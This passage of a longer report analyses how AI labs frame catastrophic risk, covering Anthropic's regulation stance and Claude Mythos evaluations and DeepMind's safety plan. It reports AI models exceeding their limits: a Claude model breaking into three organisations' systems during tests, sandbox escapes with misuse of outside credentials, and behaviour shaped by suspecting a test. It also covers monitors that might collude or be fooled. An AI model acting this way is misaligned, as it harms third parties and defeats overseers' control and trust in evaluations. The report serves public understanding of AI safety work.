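| Startup with $50 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending; trains a model of the same size | lighter duties | full duties |
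| Company with $600 million in AI revenue; trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | none | full duties |

Sacks's claim about startups is weak by this test. Almost every startup would be exempt from both sets of rules, and one that spends over $1 billion a year on research is not fragile. Anthropic itself would be subject to both sets in full, and fines under its proposal would increase with a company's worldwide revenue.

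However, the burden would be uneven among the covered companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.3% for one earning $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025. Developers just above the size threshold therefore have the most to lose, and the June proposal would cover more of them. Anthropic also wants an agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better. If training gets cheaper, a capability threshold could cover much smaller companies, unless the size test stays.

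Developers who publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint than startups in general. Anthropic can restrict Claude or add a new classifier after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A failed test before release would therefore hurt an open developer more. In July 2026 Amodei denied that he wanted to ban open models and said that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should face mandatory testing, Capital Brief reported. He also asked for a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. A crackdown would directly protect Anthropic's investment. But a dangerous model is a bigger problem when nobody can recall it, so the unequal burden of testing doesn't prove a bad motive.

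The proposal on state law counts in Anthropic's favour. A large company usually gains when a weak federal law overrides strict state ones, and Trump had asked Congress to override state rules. Anthropic urged Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Under its framework, obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework spelled out the override of state law "far more fully" than the tests and institutions on which everything else would depend.

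A company can also capture regulation by steering lawmakers towards rules it already follows, and the evidence for this is better. Anthropic helped to draft SB 53, which requires the kinds of safety framework and report that the company was already publishing. The June framework would require a risk report every six months, while Anthropic's policy commits it to one every three to six months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in July, defines a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words as Anthropic's framework, though both closely follow SB 53.

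Some critics on the safety side accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation. A summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes the case that the company "lobbied against strong regulation" and retreated from earlier promises. Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Those mixed feelings fit a company that wanted rules it could live with better than one hoping to crush small rivals with heavy rules.

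Rules of that kind still raise costs for careless competitors, who have to start paying for work that Anthropic already does. Anthropic gains from this, and so does the public if the work is worth doing. Readers cannot tell from a law's text which gain the company had in mind, because a sincere believer in AI risk might support the same law as a cynic.

Internal messages that discussed thresholds in terms of which competitors they would hurt would strongly support Sacks's charge. So would lobbying to remove the exemption for small companies, or to let the largest labs choose the approved evaluators. It would also look bad if Anthropic backed strict testing until a Claude model failed and then asked for softer rules. The charge would be much harder to defend if Anthropic supported a law that required more of it than it already does, and kept supporting that law after a regulator had delayed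 one of its own models while a rival's went on sale.

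## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Claude Mythos Preview

When Amodei called for mandatory tests of frontier models in June 2026, his main evidence came from his own company's staff. That spring, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic kept the model off general sale. The team's warning was much more specific than anything in Amodei's essays, and outsiders could check parts of it.

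### A red team that has to publish

Logan Graham, a machine learning researcher who had advised the British prime minister on science and technology, helped found the team in 2022. It tries to protect people outside Anthropic from the company's products, whereas a conventional security red team attacks its employer's systems to protect the employer. Graham's team studies what Claude could do for someone who wanted to cause harm and what next year's models may be able to do. It had 11 members when the Wall Street Journal profiled it, according to Ben's Bites, and about 15 by September 2025.

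The Frontier Red Team's job includes publishing its results. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported that similar groups at other labs were not explicitly given this task. She also reported that the team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leadership. Clark called this a "very intentional decision" because he wanted the team's evidence to inform public debate as well as the company's own choices.

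In March 2026 the team moved with Clark into the Anthropic Institute. Public Policy became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, who had worked at the White House and the payments company Stripe, so the red team no longer shares a department with Anthropic's lobbyists. The two groups still have close ties, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes turning technical findings into evidence for officials and industry as part of the researchers' work.

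Clark told Goldman he expected the team's work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he said safety was the main purpose. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, thought the team's position in the policy division probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how safety talk "doubles as strategy". Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, said the test of Anthropic's seriousness would come when its policy team raised a national security concern that conflicted with the company's business interests.

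The team had also published many results that were not alarming, which makes its warnings harder to dismiss. In Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), it described "early warning" signs in cybersecurity and biology, but judged that the models of the day fell short of posing a substantially higher risk to national security. A joint test with the US nuclear security agency found that Claude did not reveal sensitive nuclear information. In August 2025 the team wrote on Anthropic's red-teaming blog that Claude often placed in the top quarter of entrants in hacking competitions designed for people, but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems.

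Graham has since become blunter. In July 2026 he warned on Fox Business that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves, and he asked for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*).

### One test, in numbers

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a test related to biological and chemical weapons, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes at length. It helps Anthropic to judge whether a model has reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with new weapons. (Its models have already reached CB-1, the threshold for known ones.)

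Participants used the model on one of two research scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. They had 16 hours to produce a report. Graders scored the reports and estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce them without the model.

They estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, seven and a half times as long as the participants had. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers only loosely related to the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging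 which technical details mattered.

People who had just used the model, or graders reading the results, estimated the time savings by judging what would have happened without it. The low feasibility scores are more informative because they are based on what the participants produced. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

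### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a scheme to give the model to organisations that maintain important software. The Frontier Red Team published its assessment the same day. T3-CIDERS (2026), a cybersecurity training project, noted that the model could identify weaknesses in source code and also build and run attacks that exploit them.

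A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A single vulnerability in a modern browser or operating system rarely gives an attacker control, so a serious attack usually combines several exploits. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Mythos Preview reportedly linked four vulnerabilities to escape the sealed-off area where a browser runs code from websites and then gain higher privileges on the computer. Anthropic said this would have taken security experts weeks.

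The red team worried most about that ability to link exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn vulnerabilities into parts of an attack and assemble them into a complete one, and that this was one of the main reasons for a restricted release. Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because a flaw has to be found before it can be fixed, but a finished attack is mostly useful to attackers. Software makers also need time to write repairs and get users to install them, so a few weeks' head start can matter a great deal to them.

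Eleven other organisations joined at the launch: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. The programme's purpose was defensive, and the public could not buy the model. Anthropic later divided the programme into three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

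The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked AI's hacking ability since 2023, tested the model independently. It used capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a simulated system to retrieve hidden data, and longer, multi-step simulations. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported continued improvement on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulations. It called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when performance was already rising fast. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

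### Scarcity as advertising

A sceptic would point out that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for a model it had not released commercially. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never done this before. The card's abstract describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Defenders did not need to know about improvements unrelated to security, but customers and investors would be glad to hear of them.

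Some of the security press also thought the alarm was excessive, as in Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems*. The question came up often enough that Ho compiled all the public evidence on it in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, for the research group Epoch AI. The sceptics' best technical point comes from an analysis by IAPS, a policy institute. Researchers had already used older models, with careful prompting, to write sophisticated exploits in hours, and weaker models inside purpose-built systems had outperformed stronger ones. A capable attacker without Mythos Preview was therefore at less of a disadvantage than the announcement implied.

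But Anthropic risked being contradicted in a way that OpenAI did not when it first withheld GPT-2. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products, both had access to the model, and their engineers would have known within days if it had been ordinary. AISI's results came from a government body with no interest in Anthropic's sales.

The claim about finding flaws held up best. The model family helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026).

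Events also bore out the claim that such models could break into real systems, though none of the cases involved the criminal use that Anthropic's restrictions were meant to prevent. In July 2026 the company reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations without authorisation. Days later AISI reported unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. AISI had given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

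There is less evidence about the criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved a Mythos-class model. The restrictions may have worked, or attackers may have been managing well enough with cheaper models. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so the cases don't show how many attackers used something else.

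The restriction ended nine weeks after the April announcement, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a public model of the same class. Fable and Mythos have since shared one underlying model, with different safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Available to everyone | Available to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | no model of this class | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners |
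| 9 June | Fable 5, with strict safeguards | Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may search source code for vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations and individuals |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass a cyber or life sciences check |

By September, any customer could use Claude for some of the work that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders in April. This shows that the company thought it could manage the danger within weeks. It doesn't show that the April warning was false, because the company had built safeguards in the meantime, the first defenders had used the model for five months, and the red team had been more worried about complete attacks than about finding flaws.

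The financial cost is hard to estimate. For nine weeks Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model while its competitors were selling theirs. The safeguards then made the public version less useful. When they triggered in Fable 5, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a weaker model answered instead, even though the question was sometimes harmless. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its protection was as strong as before. If so, Fable 5's safeguards had been blocking many legitimate requests.

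In return Anthropic got worldwide attention, a joint project with some of the largest buyers of AI, and the central example for Amodei's policy proposals. It did not use scarcity to raise the price, since Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5. The delay was better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, because Anthropic had paying customers to disappoint. But these benefits offset at least part of what Anthropic gave up, and nine weeks is a small sacrifice. The delay only partly answers Lin's question about what the company would do if caution threatened its business.

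### How a scenario becomes a verdict

Loss of control is harder to assess than cyber capability, which can be scored with a test, because in the worst case the model hides what it would do. In its risk reports, Anthropic therefore breaks the scenario into claims and argues for each one.

The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August show the structure. Anthropic's name for the loss-of-control scenario is misalignment in high-stakes settings. Put in plainer words, the main steps are:

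1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm in secret.
2. The faults that Anthropic knows about would cause little harm on average.
3. A severe hidden fault that affects the model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
4. A severe hidden fault that appears only in some situations would also cause little harm on average.
5. If a known or situational fault did lead towards catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop it.
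6. If the fault was hidden and affected everything, the safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop it.

Anthropic adds that its list of scenarios is good enough and that the risk of someone having deliberately built a disloyal model is low.

Together, the third and sixth claims imply a chance that a model has such a fault and the safeguards fail. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The safeguards then fail 40% of the time, and the combined chance is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the phrases mean 5% and 50% instead, the chance is 2.5%, about three times as high, though many people would use the same words for both pairs of numbers.

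Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, none of which is strong enough alone. They rest on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Two of the four justify only "somewhat unlikely". The arguments may not be independent, which would make them weaker in combination. If models behave better when they recognise a test, that would distort both what Anthropic learned from earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is not independent evidence that Claude can be trusted.

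Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It could have treated the break-ins as faults in the test set-up and left the rating alone, which suggests that it does not use risk reports only for reassurance.

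### The rating for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic kept the risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 at "low", which describes the danger from that particular model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also judged current models low-risk in September, but he personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Some of the most relevant evidence came from tests of whether a model stays inside its sandbox. AI agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can use. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains how Anthropic tests this. Researchers deliberately weaken a sandbox, give the model a routine task inside it, and put something outside that would help complete the task. They record whether the model reaches outside and, if it does,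 what it does there.

Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but misused what they found much less often. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. The gap between the two newer models is too small to mean much, but both did this far less often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to cyber defenders in June.

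These scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. A reduction of 96% would take a model from reaching outside in 30% of scenarios to about 1%. An effect that large suggests that models often went outside because nobody had clearly told them not to, which is less frightening than a hidden wish to escape.

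The main reason for caution is that Mythos 5.2 often treats its situation as a test. According to Pogorelec, it voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for unvoiced suspicion. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states during simulated conversations, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

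cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the model also recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. All the misuse would have happened in the other 57%, at a rate of 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. That is worse than 3.1% but far below 39%. The improvement on Mythos 5 would disappear only if the model recognised many more of the scenarios as tests than the investigators could detect. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic's methods, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating.

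### What changed in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Much depends on these verdicts because in February 2026 Anthropic removed the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy that tied particular results to particular protections. Under the earlier policy, for example, the red team's 2025 findings on Claude Opus 4 led the company, as a precaution, to tighten security around the model's weights and block questions that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

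Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if such protections were not ready in time, arguing that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Critics on the safety side called the change a retreat. The old promise applied whatever competitors did, but the new commitment to delay a model applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the model roughly in line with the existing trend. Three months later, OpenAI gave its own Astra model the highest rating for cyber danger. Under those conditions, Anthropic would seldom have to delay a model.

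The company now publishes more about its plans in return. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists dated goals and an estimate of how likely the company is to meet them. In February Anthropic set out to build an internal system for finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards that would match all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Outsiders can see if Anthropic misses a dated goal, but the company can change its goals, and it judged this result itself.

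Anthropic kept revising the policy after February. The August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to redactions and to how the company reviews its reports. The new thresholds aren't necessarily weaker, but changing thresholds between risk reports makes their verdicts harder to compare.

The threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, is already in dispute. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz strongly objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Faster research may not produce an equal gain in progress, so METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision could both be right. But the central estimate is so close to 2 that if it rose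 slightly, Anthropic would have to either declare the threshold crossed or explain why METR's figure does not count.

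## Google DeepMind's safety plan, and the companies that say less

Anthropic has warned of catastrophe through essays, a red team's findings and regular risk reports. Google DeepMind's fullest account of the danger is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of more than 100 pages that Shah, Irpan and colleagues published in April 2025. The paper explains how the company hopes to build AGI without "severe harm", and which parts of the problem it leaves to others.

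The paper's 30 authors include Rohin Shah, the first author, who heads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist. They present the plan as Google DeepMind's own approach, so it carries more weight than a statement made in a personal capacity. Two of the people who wrote this plan for catastrophe, Dragan and Popa, later wrote the public safety announcement for a new model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

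### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who or what is at fault, because that affects which remedies work.

| Risk | What happens | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells an AI system to do harm, such as attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, such as giving supervisors a convincing answer that it knows is wrong | Yes |
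| Mistakes | An AI system does harm without knowing it, such as overloading a power line that needs maintenance | No, because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of it |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is to blame | No, because a developer can do little about it alone |

Google DeepMind's safety plan uses "knowingly" very broadly. If training has taught a model to believe that some harmful act is good, and the model does it, that counts as misalignment.

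Google DeepMind's safety plan defines severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", but doesn't set a threshold. A fatal crash by a self-driving car is too ordinary to count, the permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts, and the plan leaves society to decide about everything in between.

Google DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, meaning a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see nothing that would stop progress at the human level, and think that automated research could set off a runaway feedback loop. Since there may be little time, they favour safety methods that engineers can quickly add to current training methods.

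Much of the plan also depends on the assumption that AI's general ability will not leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. If progress is that smooth, developers can learn from each generation of models what problems to expect in the next. DeepMind's researchers say that if AI jumped in a single step from 2025's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very likely miss some major problem.

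### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Google DeepMind first tries to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because people can't reliably judge the work of a system more capable than they are. One proposed remedy is to reward two copies of the model for finding even subtle flaws in each other's answers and explaining them to a human judge. Developers train the model on the judge's verdicts, then look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and train on those too.

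Engineers design the second line of defence on the assumption that the first has failed. They treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can reach, logging what it does and having other AI systems watch it. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more. If the first monitor flagged 90% of harmful actions and the second recognised 90% of those, the pair would catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The second monitor checks only what the first one flags, so improving the second could not raise the total above 90%.

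Shah and colleagues point out weaknesses in their own plan. The monitors are also AI systems and could collude with the model they are monitoring. If developers train a model to satisfy its monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They thought a company could argue that the models of 2025 were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but warned that this argument might soon no longer hold. They were "currently far from" being able to show that a model is safe by understanding its internal workings.

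OpenAI's Superalignment team had made automated alignment research its main goal. Google DeepMind treats this automation as a way to speed up its own research when it becomes feasible.

Google DeepMind's plan leaves a lot to other people. It calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, because an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to a less careful company's model. It also leaves the new dangers of superintelligence to future work. The point about attackers is correct, but it commits Google DeepMind to little, and it is convenient for a company to say that safety depends on its competitors. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

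### Catastrophe in the language of a research paper

Shah and colleagues list numbered assumptions and follow each with its implications for research, whereas Dario Amodei asks readers to picture a possibly hostile country of geniuses. They discuss the runaway feedback loop under "Acceleration" and conclude that it would leave developers "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They place extinction-level risk at one end of a scale of harms, with a citation.

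Their most vivid example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by calculation because they could not test it. For the same reason, when the harm could be severe, the authors reject their usual advice for new technology, which is to release it gradually and fix problems as they appear.

Taken together, the claims in Google DeepMind's paper are as alarming as Amodei's. Within five years someone may build a system more capable than nearly all skilled adults, the company does not yet know how to show that such a system is safe, and the possible results include the permanent destruction of humanity. These claims appear on separate pages, so a journalist has to combine them to get a headline.

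Jack Clark of Anthropic (2025), writing in *Import AI 407*, commended Google DeepMind, a competitor, for its honesty about misalignment. He was "perplexed" that such worrying statements from the whole industry did not get more attention, and added that some people even took them for "galaxy brained marketing". Marketing is a less likely explanation for this paper than for an essay released to the press, because few customers will read 100 hedged pages about monitoring, though the paper may help with recruitment. The statement also carried little risk of embarrassment for the company, which had only called something plausible.

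### What the company holds back

Google DeepMind publicised the plan on 2 April 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described, among other things, measures against hackers and the theft of model weights. On 1 April, the Financial Times reported that the company was making it harder for its scientists to publish.

The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers. According to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), three of the former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that, besides the six-month wait for some papers, researchers had to get several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who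 could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the startup Iris.ai warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation. Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing research and that its updated policies would still let its teams publish.

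A general safety plan could easily pass such a review because it reveals no trade secrets or specific faults in Gemini. If the three former researchers are right, a paper showing that Gemini failed a safety test that other models passed would be less likely to get through. A lack of embarrassing papers about Gemini is therefore weak evidence that there were no embarrassing results to find.

The company's launch reports have improved. In April 2025 Fortune reported that the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out weeks after the model, and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out the same month as the model and is 217 pages long. It covers weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outsiders.

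### Is AI speeding up Google's research?

The Argon report finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. On 29 November 2026, about six weeks after the launch, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over running Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis earlier that year. He said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

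Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, to mean that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the process runs by itself. In that looser sense, both statements can be true. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives some of the October figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A large gain in one stage of a project can also have a much smaller effect on the total time. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the project still takes 70% + 10% = 80% as long as before.

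The dates also differ, since the report's coding figures end in September and Kavukcuoglu was speaking after Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Releasing several versions of one generation quickly is not the same as faster scientific progress.

Still, the two explanations of Google's success don't fit together well. In October, Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If AI's help was a major cause of the recent gains, it is hard to see why its effect on the pace of research was insignificant a few weeks earlier.

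Each statement was convenient for Google in its context. Google tracks automated AI research as a danger under its safety framework, so a finding of rapid acceleration would have prompted calls for more safeguards. The interview reached investors in a company that plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and many of them would like to hear that its AI is improving itself. Turing Post cites a reported memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the end goal as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself". None of this shows that either statement was dishonest. The October finding deserves more weight because Google published figures with it, and the company could settle much of the question by repeating the measurements on its later models.

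### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compared how openly AI companies discuss extreme risks. It found that DeepMind's Hassabis and Legg often raised the subject in interviews, but that Google's own leaders did not raise it. Hassabis called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at an international AI summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

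The 2026 leadership change moved Google DeepMind closer to Pichai's side of that split. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of the lab, to spend more time on the future of AGI, and that Kavukcuoglu would run it and report to Pichai. Hassabis can still warn people about AI's dangers, but he no longer directs the lab's daily work.

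Meta and its leaders rarely address extreme risks, according to the institute, and have sometimes ridiculed the idea. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024. He wanted to see at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was less dismissive. He worried about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company controlling very strong AI, thought it made sense to focus on biological weapons, and called deception by models a "longer-term theoretical" risk. LeCun, Meta's most outspoken sceptic, left at the end of 2025. Meta's safety staff have a much lower profile than Google DeepMind's, though some Meta and Google employees signed a 2026 joint statement, quoted by Clark, about AI advancing faster than people's ability to control it. In a safety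 framework it has published since February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of risk the company can't reduce.

xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, does not talk about catastrophe, although its founder, Elon Musk, does. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, and in 2025 he said AI will be in charge in the long term. The institute found no information about extreme risks in the company's own public communications. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". It launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published a short one in August. The company has no publicly prominent safety team to explain how Musk's fears affect its work.

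DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models. It released V4 in April 2026 and put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that is right, the dangerous abilities that American labs report could reach freely available models within months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and in mid-2025 the institute found that the company did not discuss extreme risks at all. The institute saw some change by the end of the year. DeepSeek's head of AI governance had spoken at a conference about ethical guardrails, and a researcher, Chen Deli, had told a state-backed conference that AI would "shake society to its core" by ending human work. Chen's warning was about jobs, and neither talk was a published account of catastrophic risk.

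California's SB 53 has taken effect since the institute made its comparison, and Meta and SpaceX are both large enough that all its requirements apply to them. They now have to publish safety frameworks, so their frameworks are weaker evidence of concern than they were when publication was voluntary.

### Why a company might say nothing

Companies may be quiet because their leaders don't believe in the danger. There is good evidence for this at Meta, where LeCun and Zuckerberg explained their doubts, but not at xAI, since Musk has described the danger more bluntly than most chief executives.

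DeepSeek's silence could come from state control, its founder's habits or both. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. But the Chinese state does not forbid the subject altogether. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

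Some evidence suggests that commercial caution partly explains how Google talks about AI risk. Former Google researchers described a reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad, and Google has more established businesses to protect than Anthropic does, including search and advertising. A small lab can attract staff and customers with a reputation for worrying about safety, but for Google, headlines about extinction are mostly a nuisance.

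The idea that legal caution keeps the three companies quiet rests mainly on inference. SB 53 punishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lawyer might advise a company to say as little as possible about it. A written prediction of harm could also help someone who sues after the harm occurs. These are good reasons to stay quiet, but no leader at the three companies has given them publicly.

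A company may stay silent for many reasons, so its silence is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. But silence leaves outsiders without claims they could check. Critics can challenge Google DeepMind's assumption of smooth progress, for example, because Shah and colleagues wrote it down.

### MIRI's criticism of the frameworks

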